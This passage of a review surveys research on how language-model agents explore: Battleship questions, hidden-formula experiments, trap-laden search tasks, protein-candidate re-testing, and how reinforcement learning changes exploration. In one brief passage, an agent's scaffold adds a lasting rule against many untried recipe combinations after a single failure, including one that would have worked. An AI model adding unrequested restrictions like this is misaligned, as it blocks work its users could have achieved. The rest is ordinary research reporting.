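$$\text{EIG} = H\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p\big) - H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

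The first term is the Captain's uncertainty about which answer she will hear. The second is the part of that uncertainty due only to the Spotter's mistakes, which give her no information about the board. Grand and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, so the second term is 0.469 bits.

Suppose that eight arrangements of the ships are still possible and equally likely. The Captain could ask three kinds of question:

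- "Is there a ship in the top row?" is true of four arrangements, so $p$ is 0.5. The chance of hearing "yes" is also 0.5, and the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the most that any question can achieve.
- A question that is true of only one arrangement has a $p$ of 0.125. The chance of hearing "yes" is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2, and the gain is 0.722 − 0.469 = 0.253 bits.
- A question whose answer the Captain already knows has a $p$ of 0 or 1, and the gain is zero.

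If she asks the first question and hears "yes", the probability of each of the four matching arrangements rises from 12.5 to 22.5 percent. The other four fall to 2.5 percent each rather than zero, because the Spotter may have made a mistake.

The software translates the question into a short program. A real game has too many possible boards to list, so the software runs the program on a sample of them and takes the weighted share of "yes" results as $p$.

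### Asking well and aiming well

People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game, and few were redundant. Llama 4 Scout, a small model from Meta, and GPT-4o asked 14 or 15. An expected gain of zero was found for 18.5 percent of Scout's questions and 14.6 percent of GPT-4o's. Scout also tended to use up its questions at the start, while people and GPT-5 saved some for later, when they could ask about what their shots had revealed.

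Questions didn't count as shots, so players gained nothing by asking fewer of them, and the human pairs who asked more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). The weaker models struggled because they asked less informative questions and made poor use of the answers.

To see which of these mattered more, Grand and colleagues replaced parts of the Captain's job with calculation:

- For questions, the model proposed up to ten and the software picked the one with the highest expected gain. Several of the same researchers had used this approach on single board positions in *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024).
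- For shots, the software fired at the square most likely to contain a ship, given the sampled boards.
- For the decision between the two, the software estimated the best chance of a hit after asking, multiplied it by 0.95 and compared it with the best chance now. If a question would raise the expected chance from 30 to 40 percent, the software asked it, because 0.95 × 40 is 38.

Improving the questions alone nearly eliminated redundant ones but raised Scout's and GPT-4o's targeting scores by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. All three methods together raised Scout's score from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5 playing unaided. In simulated matches on the same boards, Scout's win rate against people rose from 8 to 82 percent. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from the question or shot method. The two weaker models had therefore been failing largely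 at using what they learned from exploration, much like the older models that misread a finished bandit record.

By the end, however, software was choosing every shot and deciding when to ask, and the language model only suggested questions. The method also needs a program to generate possible boards. People can write one for Battleship or for Guess Who?, where the question and shot methods raised Scout's success rate from 30 to 72 percent. For an open-ended project, nobody knows how to list or sample the possible states of the world.

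### Experiments on a hidden formula

Running an experiment is another way to ask a question. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to work out a hidden formula with three to five variables, such as $A + B/C$, by setting the variables and observing the output. The study had no human players, and all seven models, including GPT-4o, are now old.

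The researchers called an experiment strategic if it changed only one variable, as science teachers recommend. In hand-labeled runs of the better-performing models, only 22 percent of experiments were strategic when the models had neither examples nor guidance. The other 78 percent either changed several variables at once or repeated an earlier setting. The researchers counted these two kinds together, so we can't tell how often the models repeated a setting.

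Guidance to change one variable at a time raised the strategic share to 92 percent. The share of formulas solved rose much less, from 12.6 to 24.7 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16.1 to 19.5 percent for GPT-4o. These gains were not all due to better experiments, because the guided models were also told how to reason about results and whether their formula was right, and could then try again.

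Two further comparisons test how much the choice of experiments matters. In one, the researchers supplied data in which only one variable changed at a time, so the model only had to interpret it. Across 21 combinations of seven models and three prompts, success was higher in eight cases, lower in eight and the same in five, compared with when the model gathered its own data. In the other, they took a prompt that already guided the order of steps and added the advice to change one variable at a time. Success rose in 16 of 21 cases, usually by a few percentage points. So good experimental habits probably help a little, but most failures occurred because the models couldn't find the formula in the data.

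Changing one variable at a time is also not always the best strategy. Suppose a player sets $A$ to 7, $B$ to 11 and $C$ to 13 and sees 7.846. If the formula uses each variable once and contains no other numbers, only $A + B/C$ gives this result. A player who could check every possible formula would need only this experiment, which the study's labels might well count as non-strategic. The models had no tools to do this checking.

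### What players already know

Prior knowledge is the main problem in interpreting results from many of these games. Players of Little Alchemy 2 have published its recipes online, so a model may have seen them in training. People also bring knowledge to the game, such as that fire heats water, but few have read thousands of recipes. If a model chooses "human" because it remembers that it leads to many other elements, the analysis will count that choice as empowerment. Some of the 177 elements o1 found may reflect memory.

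Changing the names may not solve this. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played several disguised versions of tic-tac-toe, including one based on a magic square of numbers, and often recognized the game from its rules alone.

A safer approach is to invent the rules. For *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 text games with hidden rules and a hidden goal. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model that played them all, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When the researchers told Gemini the rules, without any advice on strategy, it won 69. Gemini could therefore plan well enough to win nearly every game, and it had lost most of them because it didn't know the rules. The result doesn't show whether Gemini ran the wrong experiments or drew the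 wrong conclusions from them.

At least one person beat each game at the first attempt, but many players were puzzle enthusiasts, so this is weak evidence of how an average person would do. On levels that both people and Gemini beat, they took about the same number of steps (49 and 46). That comparison leaves out every level Gemini failed to beat, where a difference in exploration would matter most.

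Even when the rules are invented, performance in one game may not predict performance in another well. *ExplorationBench* (2026) tested AI systems in two artificial worlds, and their rankings in the two were only weakly correlated (0.35).

### Settling for a partial success

The models Pan and colleagues tested are now old, and the closest evidence on newer ones comes from different games. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents and college students played 20 new games several times each. Some rules are deliberately odd, such as one that gives players a promotion for stealing a colleague's lunch.

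The best student in each game reached an average peak score of 84, compared with 80 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82 for the older Opus 5 in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. This doesn't show that people are better at these games, because the researchers compared the best of 21 to 30 students per game with an agent's average over repeated trials. The top five students averaged 75.

The difference in behavior is more informative. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the top three students' successive attempts had a similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for agents. After a worse attempt, the students set a new personal best on the next one 33 percent of the time, and agents 22 percent. Choosing students by their peak scores probably exaggerates the second difference, since it favors people who had a sudden success.

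In one run of a game about making gems, Opus 5 failed several times, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept using the recipes it already had. In another run, the scaffold rewrote the agent's instructions after each attempt. After one failed combination, it added a lasting rule against many combinations the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked.

An agent may also repeat itself because nothing in the task gives it a reason to stop. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), players chose which of six potions to brew on each of 144 turns. The 175 people tended to learn one recipe after another. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, and Qwen3 32B often found one that worked and kept making it. These two models succeeded more often than people during the game, but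 did worse on a surprise test of all six recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. The main differences remained when the researchers replaced the potions and ingredients with invented words.

Brewing the same potion 100 times is evidence of a propensity, not a mistake, because nobody had asked the players to learn every recipe. A test with a fixed goal can't reveal this propensity.

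Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, gave models a choice between a slow method and an invention. The player has to open nine to eleven doors with a limited number of actions. Examining a door yields a random key and a random shard. The player can keep examining doors until all the keys turn up, or try combining shards, because one pair makes a machine that can produce any door's key. The chance of success is

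$$S = C \times R \times E + G$$

where $C$ is the chance of collecting the right shards, $R$ the chance of then building the machine, $E$ the chance of winning once it exists, and $G$ the chance of winning without it. Larger models were generally better at collecting the shards and using the machine, but often less likely to build it. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Overall success still tended to rise with size, so a test that recorded only wins would have missed that the larger models were more likely to leave the invention untried.

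## Search tasks with a fixed budget

In most discovery games, nobody knows how well a sensible player would have done, so it is hard to judge an agent's search. In a simpler design, the agent has a fixed number of queries and only the best thing it finds counts. For comparison, the experimenter runs a short script on the same task with the same budget. If the script finds something better, the agent has searched badly.

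Trying something new also has a smaller downside here than in a bandit, because a poor result uses up one query but doesn't lower the final score.

### Three searches with traps

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three search tasks with a fixed budget, each with mediocre solutions that are easy to find early.

In HillSearch, the player searches a hidden curve over the numbers from 0 to 10 by naming a number and learning the curve's height there. Seven of the hills are 1 to 5 units high, and one very narrow hill is 20 units high. A player who finds a 5-unit hill and keeps probing around it will never find the 20-unit one. The script uses 80 percent of its queries to cover the whole range, with one query in each of many equal slices, and the rest to search close to the highest point found so far.

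TreeSearch hides a value at every node of a tree, and the player can only open nodes next to open ones. Six gateways lead out of the starting point. Behind three of them, the values start at 2, rise by 1 for six steps and then almost stop rising for more than thirty steps. Behind the other three, they start at 1 and rise by 4 at every step, reaching 45 at the twelfth node. The script picks its next node at random but favors nodes whose parent had a high value.

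A trap path looks better than a good path only at the gateway. One step further in, the trap path shows 3 and the good path shows 5. A player who opened every gateway and one node behind each would use 12 queries, see which paths were rising fast, and reach a 45 with ten more queries.

In MaxSatSearch, the player sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions the setting meets. Eighty of the conditions are copies of one that requires four particular switches to be right at the same time. Those four switches appear in no other condition, so they affect the count only when all four are right. A random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right. The script tries random settings for half of its budget, then changes one switch at a time in its best setting. With a budget of 36 queries, the random half alone has a 69 percent chance of finding the right combination.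 A player who changes one switch at a time from the start mostly changes the other 11 switches, and so keeps testing the same wrong combination of these four.

These are the average scores with 36 queries, as a share of the best possible result:

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
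| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 ran only at its minimal reasoning setting, so these results don't show what it can do with more reasoning. More reasoning did not reliably help the smaller models, and GPT-5 mini did worse with it on all three tasks.

The table covers only one instance of each task. This matters most for HillSearch, where a ranking of models based on one curve is unreliable. When JafariRaviz and colleagues used a second curve, with the tall hill at 6.2 instead of 1.3, GPT-5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.41 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 0.36 to 0.83.

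The evidence for a gap between models and scripts is stronger. GPT-5 beat the script on another instance of MaxSatSearch, by 0.83 to 0.74, but it lost most of the other comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B, the only model tested on 50 random instances of each task, averaged 0.23, 0.66 and 0.42 with 48 queries, while the scripts averaged 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77. The people who wrote the scripts knew where the traps were, which probably helped, but the exact settings mattered little. The HillSearch script beat every model as long as it spent at least half of its queries on the broad search.

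### Splitting the budget

JafariRaviz and colleagues also divided the same total budget among two to four separate runs, which shared no information, and kept the best result. Splitting the budget gives a good searcher no advantage, because a single run with the whole budget could query every point that the separate runs query. This also holds in TreeSearch, because the nodes that the separate runs open all connect to the same starting point.

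For most of the models, splitting helped, which means that their single runs were far from the best possible. The researchers explain this with a simple model of diminishing returns. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that a run with budget $x$ succeeds. Splitting the budget into $p$ runs is better when

$$1 - \left(1 - q(x/p)\right)^p > q(x)$$

Suppose that $q$ grows with the square root of the budget. If a full run succeeds 30 percent of the time, a run with half the budget succeeds 21 percent of the time, and at least one of two such runs succeeds 38 percent of the time, so splitting the budget helps a weak searcher. Splitting slightly hurts a strong searcher. If a full run succeeds 90 percent of the time, each half-budget run succeeds 64 percent of the time, and at least one of the two succeeds 87 percent of the time.

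TreeSearch shows where the gain comes from. A player could enter one of the six gateways at random and follow a single path until the budget runs out. Half of such runs would end on a good path and half in a trap. The table compares this player's expected score with those of two models.

| Total queries | Runs × queries each | Random gateway, one path | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 × 48 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
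| 48 | 2 × 24 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 48 | 3 × 16 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 48 | 4 × 12 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 36 | 1 × 36 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 36 | 2 × 18 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 3 × 12 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 36 | 4 × 9 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Qwen's scores are close to this player's throughout, and plots of its runs show it following almost every path it enters to the end, so each extra run amounts to another draw of a gateway. The last row is also consistent with this, because nine queries are too few to reach the twelfth node even on a good path. GPT-5 seems to gain from extra runs for the same reason, although its single runs did slightly worse than a random choice of gateway would.

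GPT-5 gained much less from splitting its budget on the other two tasks. With 48 queries in MaxSatSearch, it scored 0.78 in a single run and 0.82, 0.74 and 0.76 with two, three and four runs. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Splitting therefore works well for a model that follows its first path to the end, but less well for one that fails in other ways.

A second remedy kept a single run but periodically replaced the full record with a summary. With 48 queries, the best version for each task raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch. The summaries added no new results, but they did more than shorten the record. The HillSearch version included a list of the unexplored gaps, a statement that the model was a new agent taking over from another, and a question about whether its predecessor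 had got stuck. The experiment can't show which of these changes helped.

### Where greedy search is enough

Greedy search does badly on tasks with traps, but many real problems have fewer traps. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compared three language models with standard search algorithms at finding the lowest point of an unknown function. The models moved in small steps from their current best point. This was good enough to win on functions with many good low points, but all three models lost to CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm, on physical design problems where the best solution was isolated. Monte Carlo tree search, another of the algorithms, covered the space quickly but used up its budget before it could refine anything, partly because of the settings the researchers chose.

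Newer models can be much better at this kind of search. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026), leading reasoning models rivaled Bayesian optimization, a standard method for problems where each query takes a lot of time or money. Their results depended heavily on the number of dimensions, the number of queries per round and how the researchers had transformed the task. In molecule design, where a model can write each molecule as a string of text, the models often beat specialist methods with a fraction of the queries. Their knowledge of chemistry probably gives them better starting points than a general-purpose algorithm has.

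### Reading errors from an agent's moves

A final score doesn't show whether an agent failed to find what it needed or failed to use what it had found. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to separate these failures using only the agent's moves.

Their agent walks around a grid it cannot see in full. Some cells contain tasks, and the agent can complete certain tasks only after others. It wins by completing a goal task within a step limit. The tasks have random codes as names, so general knowledge is no help. At each step, the software works out which destinations would be productive:

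- If no known task is ready to complete, only unvisited cells are productive, and the agent has to explore.
- If the goal task is ready, its cell is the only productive destination, and the agent has to exploit.
- If other tasks are ready and no unvisited cells remain, the agent has to exploit.
- If other tasks are ready and unvisited cells remain, either is fine.

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any productive destination. This rule misses an agent that paces up and down between two destinations, because every step takes it closer to one of them. The researchers therefore added a second test, which keeps a running score since the agent last made progress:

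$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

Here $c_t$ counts closed loops in the agent's path, $e_t$ counts crossings of the same connection beyond the second, and $n_t$ counts visits to the same cell beyond the second. When there are several productive destinations, a move that raises $S_t$ is an error. An agent can therefore look into a side corridor and come back without penalty only once. The software labels each error by what the situation required. If either choice was fine, the error counts toward both totals.

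Across 13 models, the success rate fell steadily as the logarithm of the exploration error rose. A straight line accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.947$), compared with 0.6 percent for exploitation errors. This difference follows partly from the task. An agent can't complete a task it hasn't found, and one that finds little has few chances to misuse what it knows, so it can fail with a low exploitation error. Wasted moves also use up the step limit. The correlation alone doesn't prove that exploring better would make a given model succeed more often.

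Experiments on individual models are better evidence. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 four prompts, and the one that told it to prioritize unvisited cells produced the lowest exploration error and the highest success rate. Adding a running summary of visited cells, unvisited neighbors and ready tasks helped even more. GPT-4.1's successes rose from 17 to 25 in 27 games, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went from 14 successes to 24. The summary contained only information the agents had already seen, so much of their apparent failure to explore was a failure to keep track of where they had been.

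The measure detects clumsy exploration, but it misses a consistent preference for known tasks over unvisited cells, because choosing the task is never an error when both are allowed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both won every game, but in the second half of a game, Gemini kept passing through new cells on its way to known ones, while Opus tended to go straight to its destination. In one example, Opus avoided new cells even though going through them would have given it information without lengthening its route.

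*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and Bartelt, 2025) instead measured the value of an agent's exploration. Agents moved through rooms containing balls of different values, with instructions to gather information. The exploration gap is the difference between the best possible score and the score a perfect player could get using only what the agent had seen. Six of the 11 models ended with a smaller gap than a random walk, but only three of those were clearly better. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is mainly of historical interest, though larger models did better. The method of separating what an agent found from how it used that information has since proved useful.

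### New candidates or second readings

In all of these tasks, a repeated query returns the same answer. Laboratory measurements of the same candidate vary, so a high reading may come from a good candidate or from luck. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) studied how models divide a budget between measuring new candidates and measuring old ones a second time. No measurement carries a reward of its own, so all of them are exploration in the usual sense, but Karim and Keon use the word only for measuring new candidates.

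Wellocate simulates the search for a better protein. Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, so there are 160,000 candidates. The agent orders four measurements in each of 15 rounds, or 60 in total, and then nominates one candidate. Its score is that candidate's true value, and the highest possible score is 8.76. Each measurement varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 7.3 percent. Only 7 percent of candidates work at all. If the agent orders a measurement of one that doesn't work, the software rejects the order and asks for a replacement. After three failed replacements, the agent loses that measurement.

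One of the three sets of values, the grid, is artificial. The other two come from real experiments on the proteins GB1 and PhoQ, with the letters scrambled. The scrambling was necessary because Claude Opus 4.7, when it saw GB1 with its real letters, named the best variant in the first round in 11 of 20 campaigns.

The main baseline is the guessing rule, a script that tries one-letter changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. Karim and Keon chose this number afterwards, using whatever worked best for each set of values, an advantage the models didn't have. The table shows the percentage of measurements used for re-testing and the average true value of the final pick.

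| Player | Grid: re-tests | Grid: pick | GB1: re-tests | GB1: pick | PhoQ: re-tests | PhoQ: pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
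| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |

On the grid, every model's pick was worse than the guessing rule's, but for different reasons. To separate them, Karim and Keon split the shortfall into two parts:

$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{pick}} = \underbrace{\left(V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{measured}}\right)}_{\text{exploration loss}} + \underbrace{\left(V_{\text{measured}} - V_{\text{pick}}\right)}_{\text{selection loss}}$$

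Here $V_{\text{best}}$ is the value of the best candidate that exists, $V_{\text{measured}}$ is the value of the best candidate the agent measured, and $V_{\text{pick}}$ is the value of the candidate the agent nominated.

| Player, on the grid | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing rule | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
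| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.02 |

Opus, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked well among the few candidates they had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro measured about as good a range of candidates as the guessing rule did, but then often nominated the wrong one. In 78 percent of its campaigns, it had measured its final pick only once.

Karim and Keon replayed Gemini 3.1 Pro's campaigns and replaced the last round with second readings of its top three candidates. This recovered only 23 percent of the selection loss, because by then dozens of candidates had a single reading each and four measurements could cover very few of them.

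GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five models, did best on the proteins. Its average pick was better than the guessing rule's on both. But it nominated the same candidate in 12 of its 30 GB1 campaigns, and another in 14 of its 30 PhoQ campaigns. Once Karim and Keon allowed for these repeats, the leads could have been due to chance. Sol probably did about as well as the rule or better.

### Three attempts to reduce re-testing

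Karim and Keon tried three aids on the models that re-tested most. The ledger listed every measured candidate with its number of readings, their average and its margin of error. The landscape note explained how letters contribute to a candidate's value and that working candidates tend to be neighbors. The Menu listed ten untried candidates close to the agent's best ones, ranked by a simple statistical model. These are the changes in re-testing on the grid, in percentage points:

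| Model | Ledger | Landscape note | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +4.4 | −4.7 | −18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.9 | −0.5 | −26.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −31.4 |

The ledger failed, although summaries helped in the other experiments. An agent lost in a maze needs to know which cells it hasn't visited, and a summary can list them. The summaries that helped Qwen on HillSearch also showed what it hadn't tried, whereas the ledger lists only what the agent has already tried.

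Without the Menu, Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of 3.9 different candidates in a whole GB1 campaign, and DeepSeek measured 2.4. With the Menu, each model's final picks improved by more than 3 units, which closed most of the gap to the guessing rule. On the grid, the Menu helped both models find better candidates, but they became worse at choosing among those candidates, which largely canceled the gain.

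Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test because they run short of new candidates worth trying. The Menu result supports this, but a list of untried candidates is also a suggestion to try them. The models were about as good as the guessing rule at inventing candidates. In a larger study of the same three models on the grid, the software rejected 72 percent of the models' new candidates and 74 percent of the rule's, but the rule kept proposing more. When Karim and Keon stopped counting rejections against the budget, the models still spent at least 75 percent of their measurements on re-testing.

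Some of the re-testing looks like plain repetition. In a separate one-round test, the prompt stated that readings were exact, so measuring a candidate again could add no information. The three models still used 24 to 56 percent of the round on candidates they had already measured, when that share should have been zero. It rose to between 62 and 95 percent with noisy readings, so the models did respond to noise.

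These three models ran without reasoning in the main experiment. Turning reasoning on for Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced re-testing by 7 to 12 points and led them to measure several more candidates per campaign. But they chose the additional candidates badly, and their final picks got worse, mainly because the best candidates they found were worse.

### Whether language models under-explore

The right amount of re-testing depends on the noise and on how close together the best candidates are. On the grid, the ten best candidates lie within a third of the noise's standard deviation, so a single reading of each often puts them in the wrong order. On GB1 they are spread over about three standard deviations, and on PhoQ over nearly seven. At the noise level of the real experiment, the guessing rule did best on both proteins with no re-tests. Re-testing began to improve results at about four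 times that noise on PhoQ and about eight times on GB1.

An agent that uses the same split everywhere will therefore explore too little on one task and too much on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested at similar rates on both tasks, 14 percent of the time on the grid and 11 percent on GB1. The guessing rule did best when it re-tested 24 percent of the time on the grid and about 1 percent on GB1, so Gemini re-tested too little on the grid and slightly too much on GB1.

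Many language models, including recent ones, under-explore in many tasks. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents in stores designed to steer them, the hard version hid the best product deep in 88 pages of results. In all 50 episodes that GPT-5.6 Sol failed at high reasoning effort, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best. This figure covers only the failures, so it doesn't show how often the model searched further and succeeded.

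The claim does not hold in general. GPT-6.1 Sol roughly matched a tuned script on real protein data, and leading models rival specialist methods at designing molecules, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost on the grid because it relied on single readings. The size of the problem, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the noise and whether the agent has a supply of good candidates.

The number of candidates an agent tries is also a poor measure of how well it explores. On GB1, Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an average of 46.9 different candidates per campaign and GPT-6.1 Sol measured 45.8, but Gemini's final picks had an average value of 4.90, compared with 6.36 for Sol's. Nearly all of Gemini's shortfall was exploration loss, because its 47 candidates rarely included a very good one.

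## Experiments that change how much agents explore

Comparing finished models can show which ones explore badly, but not why. To find causes, researchers change one thing, such as the training reward, the training examples or the prompt, and measure the effect on exploration. Most of these experiments use small open models, which researchers can retrain.

Training an agent usually involves two stages, either of which could reduce exploration. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example runs. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and the training software makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

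### Rewarding only success

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in three text-based worlds (a household, rooms with scientific equipment, and a crafting game) without giving them a task. They prompted the agents to learn as much as possible in up to 100 steps and let them stop earlier. Each world's software has a record of every location, object and possible action, so the researchers could use these as checkpoints and calculate the share that an agent discovered.

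| Model | Household | Science | Crafting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% in 19 steps | 29.3% in 88 | 20.6% in 22 | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 32.8% in 36 steps | 12.9% in 43 | 10.8% in 15 | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% in 37 steps | 32.1% in 63 | 15.2% in 51 | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 11.2% in 12 steps | 15.4% in 7 | 11.3% in 9 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8% in 62 steps | 89.3% in 98 | 82.5% in 97 | 89.5% |

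Training on task success lowered both small models' average coverage by about ten points. Much of the drop came from the models stopping early, especially Qwen2.5-7B. But in the household, Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many steps after training and still found slightly less.

The training method, GRPO, helps explain this. The model attempts the same task eight times, and each attempt gets a reward $R$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The software then scores attempt $i$ against its group:

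$$A^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Actions in attempts with a positive score become more likely, and actions in attempts with a negative score become less likely. This can reduce exploration in several steps:

1. Looking around earns nothing by itself. An agent that opens every drawer before completing the task gets the same reward as one that goes straight to the right drawer.
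2. Looking around uses up steps and creates more chances to go wrong. If the agent can guess where things are, the attempts that explore will probably fail a little more often.
3. Suppose six attempts go straight to the likeliest place and five succeed, while two look around first and one succeeds. Each success scores +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The direct attempts' scores add up to +1.15 and the exploring attempts' to −1.15, so exploring becomes less likely.
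4. Eventually most groups contain no exploring attempt, so the software has nothing from which to learn that exploring can help.

Ye and colleagues didn't test these steps separately, but *Learning to Explore* (2026) provides some support for them. Its agents could explore and then return to the task. When the training software compared exploratory actions with the task actions that followed them, it undervalued the exploratory ones. Exploration increased at first and then collapsed, along with task performance.

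A model trained only on tasks may do badly on the coverage test because a prompt without a task confuses it. In one household run, the task-trained agent declared itself done on its first step, possibly because it didn't understand the unfamiliar request. But it also seemed to explore poorly in its failed attempts at ordinary tasks, where it repeated actions at a rate of 63 percent and never recovered from an error. In one run, it spent its last five steps trying to cool a mug in a fridge that it wasn't standing next to.

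Ye and colleagues then mixed exploration runs, rewarded for coverage, into the training. The best mix for Qwen3-4B, five task runs for every exploration run, raised success on household tasks from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, even though the total number of runs was the same and fewer of them practiced the tasks. In failed attempts, the rate of repeated actions was 25 percent, and the agent recovered from 20 percent of its errors. Too much exploration training lowered success, which fell to 60.9 percent with ten exploration runs for every task run.

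After the mixed training, Qwen3-4B also benefited from exploring before it received its task. Exploring first raised its success rate across the three worlds from 77.2 to 79.5 percent, while the version trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first. Exploring badly can also lower success. An untrained Qwen3-4B's success rate rose by 8.6 points when it worked from notes that Opus 4.5 had made while exploring, but fell by 2.2 points when it worked from its own notes.

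This remedy depends on a list of checkpoints, which nobody has for most real work. It also credits every checkpoint equally, however useful the discovery is.

### When reward increases exploration

Reinforcement learning can also increase exploration, as *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied and colleagues) reports for bandits. Before training, Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters played a ten-armed bandit for 50 rounds. The smallest model tried 4 arms on average and the larger two tried 6.5, almost all of them in the first ten rounds. The models then mostly chose the best arm they had tried so far.

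The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to copy whatever action appeared most often in its prompt. The researchers showed this by writing histories in which one action was repeated up to 100 times. With many repetitions, the model chose the repeated action 96 percent of the time, even when that action had earned low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 percent of the time, but it was still greedy. Copying therefore can't be the only reason models settle on one arm.

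Training the smallest model for 30,000 updates, with the bandit's payoffs as the reward, increased the share of arms it tried by about 12 percentage points. When the model also earned an extra point for each untried arm it chose, it tried about 70 percent of the arms, compared with 50 percent when trained on the payoffs alone. The training also made the model less likely to copy a frequent action, though it still had a strong tendency to copy actions that had been repeated many times.

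The results probably differ from those on the household tasks because the agent can know less in advance about a bandit. Schmied and colleagues trained the model on a pool of 512 bandits with different payoffs, so it couldn't memorize which arm was best. Finding a good arm early also increased the reward in all the remaining rounds. In a household, mugs are usually in the kitchen, so an agent can often succeed by learning where things tend to be. The two experiments used different models and training methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

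*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence for this explanation. Tajwar and colleagues sampled many of a model's attempts at ten kinds of task, including twenty questions, Battleship and a murder mystery, and trained it to prefer the attempts that succeeded in the fewest turns. This improved its play on kinds of task it hadn't trained on. They gave no separate reward for exploring, but a player can rarely win these games without gathering information. Rewarding success may therefore encourage exploration when success depends on it, and discourage it when a good guess is enough.

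### Demonstrations without detours

Reinforcement learning can only reward actions that the agent sometimes tries, and which actions it tries depends partly on the examples it has imitated. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this in WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. They counted going to the next page of results, going back and returning to the home page as exploratory actions.

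These made up 0.10 percent of the actions in the human expert demonstrations, or about one in every 275 sessions. An agent trained only to imitate the demonstrations never took such an action. The share was 0.11 and 0.35 percent in two agents that then received reinforcement learning, and 1.04 percent in one that also learned from corrections.

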